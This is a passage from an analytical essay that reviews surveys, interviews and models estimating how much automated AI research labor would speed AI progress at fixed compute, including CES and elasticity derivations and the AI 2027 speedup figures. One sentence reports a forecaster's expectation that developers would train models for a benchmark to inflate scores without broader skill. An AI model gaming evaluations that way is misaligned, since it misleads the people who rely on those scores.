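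The purpose of the missing compute also matters. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland recalled the survey question as about "10x less experiment compute". The wording in the 2025 forecast is just "compute", which could include the chips that run AI assistants. This may have made little difference at the time. But AI agents now write much of the leading labs' code, so a researcher who lost 90% of all her compute would lose most of her AI labor along with her experiments. She would expect a greater slowdown than from losing experiment compute alone, so putting her answer into the formula would understate the gain from faster labor.

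The forecasters' earlier model of when AI would automate coding treated labor as the only input to software progress. Its successor, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), adds experiment compute. With Lifland's estimates for the other inputs, that change alone delays the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does all of a lab's coding far faster than its best engineers, by about a year. Drawing on interviews and surveys of researchers, the forecasters now assume that, for changes around current levels, ten times the experiment compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.40, the same as their adjusted figure from 2025. The match only weakly supports that figure, because the same people made both judgments.

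The new model still doesn't account for companies responding to a shortage of compute by shifting toward research that needs less of it. Lifland notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that a company with vast amounts of labor could do this, which might make progress faster than the model predicts. The polls may have missed this too, because a respondent who imagined continuing the same project with a tenth of the chips would give a lower number than one who imagined choosing a different project.

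## What have larger surveys, later interviews and forecasting panels found?

Forethought's interviews and the two compute polls come closest to asking how fast research would go with abundant labor and fixed compute. Other studies are larger or more recent, but they ask about this less directly. The largest, for example, asked researchers to imagine that the past had gone differently.

### Half the researchers for a decade

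AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. At least the first three surveys included a question about what drives AI progress.

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents imagined that only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the past decade, for instance 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000. They then estimated how much less AI capabilities would have progressed, as a percentage. Other parts of the question halved the work on training data, lab funding, or progress in algorithms. For computing, respondents imagined that the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. The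 table shows the medians from both surveys.

| Input reduced | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Answers, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% | 71 | 25% |
| Fall in hardware costs | 50% | 64 | 60% |
| Work on training data | 40% | 71 | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 | 50% |

The 2022 medians come from far fewer than 738 people, because each person saw only some of the survey's questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar ranking of the inputs for 2023. Respondents thought that slower falls in hardware costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. Opinions on every input varied widely.

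The question about researchers doesn't mention compute, but separate parts cover hardware costs and funding, so most respondents probably assumed that compute stayed the same. The median answer was that half as many researchers would have made 70% to 75% of the progress. If compute was held fixed, this implies that doubling the number of researchers made progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

The answers about algorithms suggest why doubling the number of researchers was expected to help so little. In 2016 and 2022, the median respondent thought that halving algorithmic progress would have halved overall progress, but that halving the number of researchers would have reduced it by only about a quarter. Both can be true if half the researchers would still have found most of the algorithms, which is likely if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The 2023 respondents ranked both algorithmic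 progress and the number of researchers near the bottom of the list of inputs, so the gap between the two may have narrowed.

Many people seem to have answered carelessly or misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues found more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and it is hard to believe that a field with half the researchers would have made no progress.

The medians for funding and hardware are also hard to reconcile. If hardware costs had fallen steadily by a factor of 5 instead of 20, chips would have cost twice as much as they did halfway through the period and four times as much by the end. On average, a fixed budget would have bought about half as much compute. Halving a lab's funding would also halve the compute it could buy and leave less money for staff, so it should reduce progress by at least a similar amount. Yet the median loss was smaller for halved funding than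 for costlier hardware, at 40% against 50% in 2016 and 35% against 60% in 2022. Not everyone answered both parts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR (2026) warns in its survey of present gains from AI tools that it is difficult for people to judge what would have happened otherwise, even in their own work.

Cheaper chips help with final training runs as well as experiments, so the high figures for hardware also don't show that experiment compute is a bottleneck. The compute polls, by contrast, covered only research progress.

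### From half a field to ten times one lab

These answers may not extend to larger changes. If each doubling of researchers makes progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, ten times the researchers would make it about 2.6 to 3.3 times as fast, and Forethought's 900-fold increase would make it 17 to 33 times as fast. Only one of Forethought's five interviewees estimated an overall pace that high, which suggests either that extra labor becomes less useful as more is added or that the two groups disagree.

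There is good reason to expect the first. With total compute fixed, halving the number of researchers in a field doubles the compute per person, while giving a lab ten times as many researchers cuts it to a tenth. People would be the scarcer input in the smaller field, so losing them could slow progress more than adding people would speed it up in a lab already short of compute.

The 2016 respondents were thinking about 2006 to 2016, when even the largest training runs used a tiny fraction of today's compute. Someone who remembers that period may reasonably think that AI research depends mostly on people, but that view may be wrong for a lab whose experiments now have to wait for thousands of chips to become free.

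The effect also depends on whether the number of researchers changes at one lab or across the whole field. A lab can use ideas published by researchers elsewhere, so it benefits from far more people than it employs. Halving the field would halve that outside help. Multiplying one lab's staff by ten would leave the outside help unchanged, so the lab's total supply of ideas might grow much less than tenfold. But separate labs often solve the same problem without telling each other. One large lab could avoid some of this duplication, which would make its extra researchers more valuable than the same number spread across the field.

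Finally, the survey question covers a decade. With half the researchers, the field would have used up fewer of its easy ideas by the end, so each remaining researcher would have found progress easier. A lab with ten times the labor would use up easy ideas faster, which would make further progress harder. This is another reason why forecasters can't use the survey to estimate the immediate effect of extra labor, which is what they want to know.

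The respondents are published authors from across the field, and many have never worked at a leading AI company, so they also differ from the people forecasters most want to hear from. Grace and colleagues report response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. They found no sign that nonresponse greatly biased the results, but small changes in wording moved some answers a lot. The survey's main advantage is that most respondents had no particular interest in the debate about automated research. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI will surpass people.

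### Interviews about automating research

Later interviews cover AI systems that do research, so they are closer to the future forecasters have in mind. But they are mostly about whether and when such systems will arrive, with much less about how fast progress would be after that.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. In 11 interviews, compute came up as a possible limit on the path to automated research, and in five, data did. Some participants saw the shortage of compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

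The other 14 may still have considered compute important, since the interviewers asked an open question about constraints and people may not have mentioned everything they believed. The question also differs from Forethought's, which asked what would still slow people down if they had all the labor they wanted. In the later interviews, AI still had to become capable of doing the research, so participants talked about creativity, research taste and whether a model can judge its own answers. One researcher at a leading company described human time as a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could do this. That researcher might still expect compute to become the next constraint.

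Participants in ten interviews also pointed out that a company must choose between using its chips for research and using them to serve customers. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If that is roughly right, a company with automated researchers would have a strong reason to move chips from customers to research. Its experiment compute could then grow severalfold without any increase in its total number of chips, and research would speed up more than in scenarios that hold experiment compute fixed. However, the company would lose revenue, and participants in ten interviews thought financial pressure would push companies to keep selling access to their best models.

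The interviews don't include an estimate of the speedup to AI progress as a whole, and the closest figures are about tools. One company researcher imagined an assistant that would make coding about five times as fast, and a participant from a nonprofit suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. In the hypothetical ten-day research cycle with four days of coding, coding five times as fast would shorten the cycle to 6.8 days, a speedup of about 1.5x.

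Most company researchers expected steady improvements to lead to automation, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas and were more skeptical of explosive growth. Company researchers said they had watched many predicted obstacles disappear. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that a colleague who brought up an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot.

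Either group could be biased. Believers often leave universities to join the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. The four former company researchers had mixed views about the path, even though they had seen progress from the inside. This suggests that experience alone does not explain the split, but only weakly, because there were just four of them and some may have left before the latest advances.

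The split isn't mainly about compute, so knowing which group is right about the path would tell us when abundant research labor might arrive, but little about how much it would speed up progress at fixed compute. For example, a researcher could expect AI to automate research within two years but think progress would then only double in speed for lack of chips, while an academic could think automation is decades away but would make progress twenty times faster.

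The counts are also rough. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, some of whom had been found by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion". One author developed the themes alone, and the AI model Claude sorted participants by their position on the path to automation.

### Hours saved

In earlier interviews for Epoch AI, published in August 2024, Owen asked eight researchers how much of their own work AI would automate over the next five years. One considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two others expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain descriptions, which could automate half or more of their current work.

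Owen also showed participants sample tasks from tests of AI research ability, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect. One researcher thought an AI that could do this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save only hours or days in a project lasting months, because that piece of code was not very complicated.

An answer about hours can be converted into a rough ceiling on the speedup. If AI did 60% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would finish 2.5 times as fast. Automating half the work would double the speed. Waiting for experiments would reduce the gain for a whole project, while new uses for cheap labor could increase it.

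Owen did not ask participants to hold compute fixed. The compute needed to run AI agents came up as something that might prevent automation in practice, particularly if the agents run their own experiments. An agent that launches an experiment to answer every small question could leave everyone else waiting longer for chips, whereas extra labor is usually expected to use the available chips more carefully.

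Six of the eight doubted that AI could do the sample tasks on its own in the near future. The lower predictions now look much too cautious, since less than two years later Claude was writing most of the code merged at Anthropic. This is a reason to distrust their predictions about timing, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstood bottlenecks, because someone can misjudge how soon AI will write good code and still know how much good code would help.

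### The chance of passing a threshold

Some surveys ask how likely progress is to speed up by at least a certain amount. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked about a tenfold speedup. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 298 people estimated the chance that machines better and cheaper than people at every task would dramatically speed up global technological progress, for example by a factor of ten. The median estimate was 20% within two years of such machines existing and 80% within thirty. Another 299 people judged an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and 53% of them gave it at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

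These questions don't hold compute fixed. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could also design chips and build factories, so a respondent who expects a tenfold acceleration may be assuming much more hardware. The questions also cover all technology, much of which depends on slow physical work. A respondent could expect AI software to improve fifty times faster and still doubt that medicine or aviation would improve ten times faster. The answers therefore don't show whether respondents expect a large or small speedup at fixed compute.

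A smaller study from August 2025 focused on AI progress itself. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Both groups estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a speedup of at least 3x. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

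The forecasters then estimated the chance again, assuming AI had reached various levels of research ability. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, while the experts barely changed theirs. But if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

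The experts evidently saw a large gap between AI beating people at month-long projects and AI replacing researchers. Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, because many expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. One participant doubted that the benchmark tests for novelty and open-ended planning, which seem important for speeding up research a lot. Another expected developers to train their models for the test, which would raise scores without giving the models broader skills.

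This study did not hold compute fixed either. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the training compute of an old one, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A lab could therefore reach the threshold by buying chips faster.

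However, both groups thought that hardware was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. Their answers are therefore mostly about software. If software and training compute contribute equally to progress, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's split, and compute grows on trend, the experts' 20% implies roughly a 20% chance of a fivefold speedup in software by the end of 2028.

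Their doubts may have had as much to do with the deadline as with bottlenecks. The scenarios supposed that AI would reach each level by 2027. If it did so only at the end of that year, and progress had been normal until then, meeting the threshold would require five years' worth of progress in 2028 alone. A forecaster who firmly expected a threefold speedup from automated research would then have to answer no. A low probability of reaching 3x also doesn't show which speedup a forecaster thought most likely, since someone who gives it a 20% chance might expect 2.5x or no acceleration at all.

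METR calls the results suggestive, because the sample is small and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Some participants also seem to have understood the threefold acceleration differently from how METR defined it. The experts generally took it to imply AI that could match people in all areas, while the superforecasters were split on this. The experts were selected for experience in technical research or in forecasting AI, not for working at the leading labs.

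The pace of progress at Anthropic has recently doubled, which moves it toward the 3x threshold. But the pilot compares progress with the average from 2018 to 2024. If progress had already risen above that average by 2025, Anthropic may be closer to 3x than a doubling suggests.

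## How are the answers turned into elasticities?

Forethought's interviewees imagined 900 times as much labor, and AI Impacts' respondents imagined half as many researchers. A forecaster may want to know what ten or a million times as much labor would do. Extrapolating to those amounts requires a formula, and the same answer can produce very different forecasts depending on the formula.

### The same elasticity at every scale

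The simplest conversion uses a constant output elasticity. A 5x speedup from 900-fold labor, which is within the range that Forethought's interviewees gave, gives an elasticity of ln 5 / ln 900, or 0.24. The lowest interview answer, 1.5x, gives 0.06, and the highest, 20x, gives 0.44. Ten times the labor would then speed up progress 1.1x at the lowest elasticity, 1.7x at the middle one and 2.8x at the highest.

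The elasticity depends on what counts as labor. If a parallel penalty raises the number of people to the power 0.5, the thirty copies of each person count as 5.5 people, and the scenario contains 164 times the labor instead of 900. The same 5x speedup then gives an elasticity of 0.32 for faster people and half that, 0.16, for more people. The 0.24 calculated from 900 times the labor is the average of these two elasticities.

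The elasticity also depends on what counts as progress. The 5x is for overall progress. For the corresponding 9x in software progress, the elasticity for faster people is 0.43.

Kwa calls a gain equivalent to faster researchers "serial uplift" and one equivalent to more researchers "parallel uplift". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the serial kind, covering meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Its best guess is that a fourfold serial speedup would make AI progress 1.75x faster, an elasticity of 0.40. With the elasticity of 0.55 in the formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, the same speedup would make progress 2.1x faster. Part of the gap may be because Kwa applied 0.55 to research and development, while AI progress also includes growth in training compute.

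A constant elasticity is convenient for small changes but puts no upper limit on the speedup. At 0.24, a million times the labor would make progress 26 times faster, and a billion times the labor about 135 times faster, all on the same chips. A single elasticity can't represent the view that experiments eventually cap the speed of progress.

### Time that labor can't shorten

Another way is to ask what share of a project people spend waiting for machines. If that share is *w*, and everything else goes *m* times as fast, then

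speedup = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*m*)

If half the time is spent waiting, doing the rest of the work ten times faster gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8x. Another tenfold increase raises the speedup only to 1.98x, and no amount of labor can raise it past 2x. The average elasticity is 0.26 over the first tenfold increase and 0.04 over the second.

The conversion also works backward, from a speedup to the share of time spent waiting. If making the work 900 times faster gives only a 1.5x speedup, two thirds of the time must be spent waiting. The share is 20% for a 5x speedup and 5% for 20x. These shares are easier to judge than an elasticity because a researcher can check them against a calendar or a log of past runs. A 5% share seems far too low for the large projects the interviewees described, but Researcher 3, who gave the 20x answer, also expected the copies to make experiments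 much smaller, which the formula doesn't account for.

### A formula with a ceiling

A CES function can represent both of these conversions and everything in between. With compute fixed at 1 and labor multiplied by *m*,

speedup = (α + (1 − α)*m*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much progress depends on compute at today's mix of inputs. Starting from today's staff, the first 1% of extra labor raises the pace by (1 − α)%. The parameter ρ determines how quickly that benefit shrinks as labor grows. When ρ is negative, *m*^ρ gets closer and closer to zero as labor increases, and only the compute term is left. Progress then can't go faster than

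ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches 0, the ceiling disappears and the formula becomes *m*^(1−α), which is the constant-elasticity formula again. There is also no ceiling if ρ is positive, as Whitfill and Wu's estimate from raw compute implies. At ρ = −1, the formula becomes 1/(α + (1 − α)/*m*), which is the time-share formula with α as the share of time spent waiting. Waiting for machines therefore corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

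Extra labor can also help less than it does in the waiting case. If a lab's chips are always busy and nobody can improve the experiments running on them, faster researchers only lengthen the queue of experiments. This is the limit in which ρ goes to minus infinity, and the speedup is 1x however much labor the lab adds. If researchers can shrink or improve experiments, ρ rises above −1.

For example, suppose α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4. For tenfold labor, 10^(−0.4) is about 0.40. The average of that and 1 is 0.70, and 0.70 to the power −2.5 is 2.4, so progress goes 2.4x faster. With 900-fold labor it goes 4.8x faster, and the ceiling with infinite labor is 5.7x, so someone with these beliefs would give almost the same answer for both amounts.

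The value −0.4 comes from a debate about whether AI could improve its own software explosively without more chips. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought applied the corresponding ρ to AI research, with α at 0.5, and got a ceiling of about 6x. Economists' estimates of ρ in other settings range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2x and 100x.

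Forethought's essay argues that such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase extrapolates far beyond the data. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also tend to be closer to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways of working when labor becomes plentiful. A factory might need years to reorganize, but very fast AI workers might do it in days or weeks.

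These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers, but they don't provide a better estimate, so Tom Davidson's essay derives one from the ceiling. After thinking about what a lab could do with abundant labor and talking to AI researchers about it, Davidson found a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. With α at 0.5, those ceilings correspond to ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2, and Davidson concluded that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This estimate is only as reliable as the intuition about the ceiling, since the formula just converts the ceiling into a value of ρ.

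Davidson also considers the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 unimportant until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But it matters earlier for the questions in these surveys. With 900-fold labor, the formula gives 10x at ρ = −0.2 and 30x at ρ = 0.

### Why one answer is not enough

The formula has two unknowns, so a single answer fits infinitely many combinations of α and ρ. The table shows four combinations that all give 2.4x for tenfold labor.

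| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | α | Speedup from 900-fold labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 2.9x | 2.9x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 4.8x | 5.7x |
| −0.27 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 6.2x | 10x |
| 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 14x | none |

A researcher who answered 2.4x could belong in any of these rows. Asking the same person how fast progress would go with unlimited labor would show which one. An answer of 5.7x means that ρ is −0.4 and the elasticity of substitution is 0.71, while an answer of 10x means that ρ is about −0.27 and the elasticity is 0.79. Because the elasticity barely changes while the ceiling nearly doubles, a useful estimate of the ceiling requires a very precise estimate of the elasticity.

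Forecasters with only one answer usually assume a value for α. Forethought sets it to 0.5, which makes the three interview figures look even further apart. The 1.5x answer for 900-fold labor implies a ceiling of 1.5x, 5x implies about 6x, and 20x implies roughly 18,000x. Nobody in the interviews proposed a ceiling near 18,000x, which comes entirely from the shape of the curve beyond the amount of labor they considered.

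The best pair of questions would be about a small change and a very large one. The answer about, say, 10% more staff depends almost entirely on α, and the answer about unlimited staff then determines ρ. But people know least about very large changes. Small changes are more familiar, but their effects are so small that a slight misjudgment greatly alters the estimate of α. If 10% more staff speeds up progress by 5%, α is about 0.5, and if it speeds up progress by 3%, α is about 0.7.

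Observed behavior can sometimes replace the second question. Kwa applied a CES function to coding and a researcher's other work, rather than to labor and compute. He started from Anthropic's report that code output per contributor had grown eightfold, and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and now divide their time optimally. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 0.5, AI has made coding 23 times faster and researchers now spend 17% of their time on it, while if the elasticity is 2, coding is 4.8 times faster and takes 83% of their time. Asking researchers what share of their time they spend coding would then reveal the elasticity. Kwa considered a coding speedup above 23x implausible, so he put the elasticity at 0.5 or higher.

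However, Kwa didn't need a precise elasticity, because his estimate of the gain in researchers' productivity only moves from 2.75x to 2.91x as the elasticity goes from 0.5 to 2. He notes that this is partly luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to the elasticity when output has grown about 7.4-fold, and the reported figure happened to be 8. The result also assumes that new lines of code are worth as much as old ones, which he doubts. The elasticity matters more for the ceiling on research at fixed compute, which has to be forecast for far more labor than anyone has observed.

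### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the newer of Kokotajlo and Lifland's models, puts several of these answers into one system of equations to forecast the automation of research and the pace of progress afterward. Its developers say that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

A summary in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes how the model estimates the research that coders and chips produce. The model first adds up human and AI labor on each coding task, then combines the tasks with a CES function in which ρ is −2. At that value, tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so a lab can't make up for neglecting one task by doing more of another. If AI did half the coding tasks at no cost and the human coders all moved to the other half, total coding labor would rise about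 2.8-fold.

The model then applies a parallel penalty to extra coders (but not to faster ones) by raising coding labor to the power 0.5. Experiment compute gets an exponent of its own, 0.65, so ten times the chips count as about 4.5 times. A second CES function combines the two into what the model calls experiment throughput:

throughput = (α × (compute^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (labor^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The median ρ is −0.155, an elasticity of substitution of 0.87. Labor and compute are therefore complements, but only slightly.

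Researchers could not estimate any of these parameters directly, so the developers relied on questions about outcomes. For example, they polled researchers on how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute, and made their own estimate of how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor. That second estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2x to 201x for the speedup.

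If the ceiling is 20x, roughly the geometric midpoint of that interval, α is 20^(−0.155), or 0.63. The 20x figure is an illustration, not the developers' estimate. With this ceiling, ten times as many coders would increase throughput 1.5x, and coders ten times as fast would increase it 2.1x. A tenth of the compute would reduce the pace to about 0.375 of its original level. The table shows how these results change at the two ends of the interval if ρ and the exponents stay the same.

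| Assumed ceiling | Ten times the coders | Coders ten times as fast | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 0.26x |
| 20x | 1.5x | 2.1x | 0.38x |
| 201x | 1.9x | 3.3x | 0.50x |

The last column shows why the poll is useful even in a model of abundant labor. A forecaster who raised the ceiling to 201x and changed nothing else would predict that a compute cut only halves the pace. If researchers say they would slow down more than that, the forecaster must also change ρ or the exponent on compute. With the 20x ceiling, a cut gives a result close to the adjusted 0.4x from the 2025 forecast, and ten times the compute gives 2.5x, which the developers now assume for changes around current levels.

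Automating half the coding, as in the example above, would increase throughput only 1.2x under the same assumptions. The parallel penalty and then the compute bottleneck each remove a large part of the gain from the extra labor.

The parallel penalty is uncertain. Another forecaster puts the power between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, ten times the coders would increase throughput 1.2x instead of 1.5x, while the estimate for faster coders would not change. The penalty may also not follow a fixed power. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that progress is limited by either the amount of research effort or the technology for dividing and coordinating it, whichever is scarcer. On that view, extra workers beyond some number could be useless today but become useful once a lab had better software for running teams of AI agents. A power estimated from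 human organizations could then overestimate the benefit of extra workers at first and underestimate it later.

### Where the model and the film argument disagree

The earlier argument about a sped-up film gives another way to convert the effect of a compute cut into a speedup. If cutting compute to a tenth slows progress to 0.375 times its normal pace, people who work ten times as fast with the same compute should make progress 10 × 0.375, or 3.75, times as fast. The AI Futures Model gives 2.1x from the same 0.375 figure.

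The whole difference comes from the exponent of 0.65 on compute. Without that exponent, the same ceiling and the same answer about a cut would imply a ρ of about −0.38, and coders ten times as fast would increase throughput 3.75x, as in the film. With it, making both the coders and the chips ten times as fast would increase throughput only sixfold, even though everything in the lab would happen ten times as fast.

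The exponent makes sense if extra compute means more chips, because experiments run in parallel duplicate each other's lessons just as people do, but it makes less sense if extra compute means faster chips. The model also speeds up only coding, while the people in the film think faster too. Kokotajlo says he wants to think more about bottlenecks on serial speed, and notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the model currently assumes experiment compute will be the bottleneck. For researchers who do everything faster, 2.1x is probably too low, even if the answer about compute is right.

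Better judgment enters the model separately. Total research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste, which is set at 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile. If a lab had ten times the coders and everyone's taste rose to 3.7, research effort would go up about 5.5-fold (1.5 × 3.7). Taste is outside the CES function, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. The model's ceiling is for unlimited coding labor, while Forethought's is for unlimited researchers of any quality, so one can be low even if the other is high.

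Forethought's interview scenario is between the two, because the copies could improve their taste only by thinking longer. With the 20x ceiling and no change in taste, the model gives 4.3x if the parallel penalty does not apply to the thirtyfold speed, and 2.9x if all 900 are mistakenly treated as headcount. Both are within the range of the interview answers. Any improvement in taste would multiply these figures.

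### What depends on the answer about compute

The poll about compute now affects forecasts other than the one Kokotajlo and Lifland first used it for. In 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how much a large cut in compute would slow the period after AI automates research. In the estimate, a company loses 90% of the chips it uses for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, and its supply stays at that level. It takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another as a company whose supply is frozen without a cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5x to 8x.

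For this estimate, the forecasters changed the model so that a better algorithm improves only the training done after its discovery. A company with a tenth of the training compute therefore needs better software to reach the same capability in a reasonable time. But software gets harder to improve as it advances, so the company also falls behind in finding it. If research effort falls by a factor of *r*, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, the two effects combine to give

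slowdown = *r*^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

The slowdown is just *r* if improvements hardly get harder to find, and it approaches the full factor of ten if they get harder very quickly. The answer about compute determines *r*, and β comes from a separate source.

If β is set to 1, purely for illustration, the slowdown is the square root of 10*r*. The Slack median of 0.6x then gives a slowdown of 4.1x, the forecasters' adjusted 0.4x gives 5x, and the lowest Slack answer, 0.2x, gives 7.1x. These slowdowns vary much less than the answers do, because the lost training compute slows the company down whatever the respondents said about experiments. In the forecast for faster researchers, by contrast, changing the answer from 0.6x to 0.2x cut the speedup from 14x to 2.8x. The forecasters attribute most of the uncertainty in their sixfold estimate to the current rate of software progress, with the polled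 elasticity as the other main factor.

The calculation also applies the polled answer to a setting none of the respondents had experienced, in which coding labor is practically unlimited and compute holds back nearly everything. Today's labs are also limited by a shortage of coders, so losing chips slows them less. In the model, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort about 2.7-fold today, with the 20x ceiling, and 4.5-fold once coding labor is practically unlimited. The estimated slowdown is therefore lower, at about 5x, for a cut made two years before AI automates coding. Respondents who answer from experience describe labs as they are now, so the adjustment for automated coding comes from the exponent of 0.65.

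## How did forecasters build a single speedup figure from the surveys?

In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. One stage on the way is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher at its company, works 30 times as fast, and has 30 copies running for every human researcher there. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this AI would make software progress 25 times as fast as people could without AI.

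The forecasters used the 25x speedup to convert human research time into calendar time. They estimated that people without AI would need 19 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the next stage, an AI far better than any human researcher. They assumed the speedup would climb from 25x to 250x during that step, which shortens the 19 years to less than four months. If it climbed from 10x to 100x instead, the step would take about nine months.

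The forecasters tried three methods of estimating the speedup.

| Method | People surveyed | Speedup | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply guesses about separate gains | none | 417x | 130x to 1,900x |
| Build up from the compute poll | 6 on compute, 8 on researcher quality | 26x | 8x to 139x |
| Adjust the answers from Forethought's interviews | 5 on overall pace, 8 on researcher quality | 24x | 5x to 112x |

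### Multiplying guesses

For the first method, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which AI labor could help and guessed a range for each. They had already done this for the superhuman coder, an earlier stage at which AI does all the coding but people still choose most of the experiments. The last column below shows what they thought a superhuman researcher would add to the coder's speedup.

| Source of the gain or loss | Superhuman coder | Added by the superhuman researcher |
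|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most urgent project | 1.5x to 3x | 1.5x to 3x |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x | 1.5x to 3x |
| Less waste, through debugging and early stopping | 1.2x to 2x | 1.5x to 3x |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1x to 1.5x | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Better research taste from more thinking | not counted | 2x to 8x |
| Better research taste from abler researchers | not counted | 1.5x to 5x |
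| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8x to 1x | 0.3x to 1x |

The coder's gains combine to 5.8x, which the forecasters rounded down to 5x. The midpoints in the last column multiply to about 74, so the two columns together give a speedup of several hundred. The forecasters' simulation gave 417x. They said this figure "feels too high" and set it aside.

They were right to, because the gains overlap, as they did in Forethought's interviews. Multiplying the interviewees' estimates for separate gains gives an average of 14x, but the same people gave an average of about 5x when asked directly about overall pace. (Both are geometric means, which treat a doubling and a halving as equally large changes.)

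However, the forecasters kept the 5x for the superhuman coder, which they had calculated in the same way. If multiplying inflated the 5.8x as much as it inflated the interviewees' estimates, the coder's speedup would be only about 2x. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the implausible result for the researcher is a reason to think 5x is too high. They also say 5x could be too low, because a superhuman coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments.

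### Building up from the compute poll

The second method starts with the forecasters' estimate, derived from the Slack poll of six safety researchers, that AI progress would speed up 7x if a lab's existing staff worked thirty times as fast. To match their definition of the superhuman AI researcher, they multiplied this by 3 for having thirty times as many workers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and by about 0.49 because copies of one AI are less diverse than a human staff. The 0.49 is the midpoint of their range of 0.25 to 0.95. The result is a speedup of about 26x.

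The two forecasters disagreed about whether to raise the 7x figure because AI doesn't sleep. An AI that does each task thirty times as fast as a person might get sixty or a hundred times as much done in a week. Lifland would have raised the figure to about 10x, which would bring the final result to 37x. Kokotajlo preferred to keep 7x, because longer hours help less than faster thinking, and because answers about ten times less compute are a poor guide to the effect of a hundred times less.

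The factor of 3 comes from brainstorming what the extra workers could do, such as monitoring, designing and analyzing experiments more carefully, or pursuing theory and other work that needs little compute. A threefold gain from 30 times as many workers is an output elasticity of 0.32, and the forecasters' interval of 1.5x to 6x corresponds to elasticities of 0.12 to 0.53.

This calculation may count some of the speedup twice. Researchers who work thirty times as fast have thirty times as long to think about each experiment. If the Slack respondents allowed for this when they estimated how well they would do with less compute, the 7x already includes part of the benefit of more careful design and analysis, and the factor of 3 adds it again. Work that needs little compute is a better reason for a separate factor, although it makes up only part of what a lab does.

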